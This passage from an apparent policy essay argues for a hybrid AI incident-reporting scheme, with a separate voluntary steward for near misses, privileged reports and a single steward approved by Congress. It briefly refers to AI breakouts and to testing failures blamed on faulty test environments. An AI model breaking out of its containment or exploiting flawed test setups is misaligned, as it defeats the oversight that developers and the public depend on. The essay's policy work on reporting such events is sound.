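Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed a wider system that combines compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public and journalists. A single authority would set minimum requirements, which agencies and private organisations could adapt, and a separate agency would investigate significant incidents. Dixon and Frase argue that each kind of reporting misses something when used alone. Recent laws support this argument. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly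 met California's definition of a critical incident, and that laws taking effect in New York and Illinois in 2027 use essentially the same definition.

The hybrid plan needs two changes to work for near misses. First, it should cover events that could have caused harm, because Dixon and Frase define an AI incident as an event that did. Second, separate bodies should receive the voluntary and compulsory reports. Dixon and Frase want reports to promote transparency and accountability, and would accept a government agency, a professional association or an oversight body as the recipient. But a company will be less candid in a voluntary report if the same office can compare it with the compulsory one. The separate bodies should use the same categories so that researchers can combine the published results.

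Congress could create the voluntary body itself. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime. Thallam also blames recent testing failures on faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented. If Thallam is right about the cause, a steward could start with experienced security engineers and would need fewer of the scarce experts in how models learn.

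Congress could design a new body to meet all seven criteria. It could deny the body enforcement powers, make its files privileged and fund it through a levy on developers. But a governing board and fixed terms may not protect the body's independence. The NTSB has both, yet in May 2025 President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended.

Congress could reduce that danger by protecting the reports instead of a particular institution. The hospitals' law already does this: its privilege covers reports to any patient safety organisation that meets federal standards. Under a similar law for AI, MITRE, a university or a new non-profit could qualify as a steward, and developers could move to another if the first lost its funding or their trust. The law would also have to cover the transfer of old reports, or each new steward would start without them.

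An industry this small should have only one steward at a time. In the earlier example of six firms, splitting them evenly between two stewards would cut each steward's chance of seeing the precursor at least twice in a year from 80% to 44%. Congress could approve one steward for five years at a time, and a panel of engineers and safety specialists from outside the companies and the government could decide whether to keep it.
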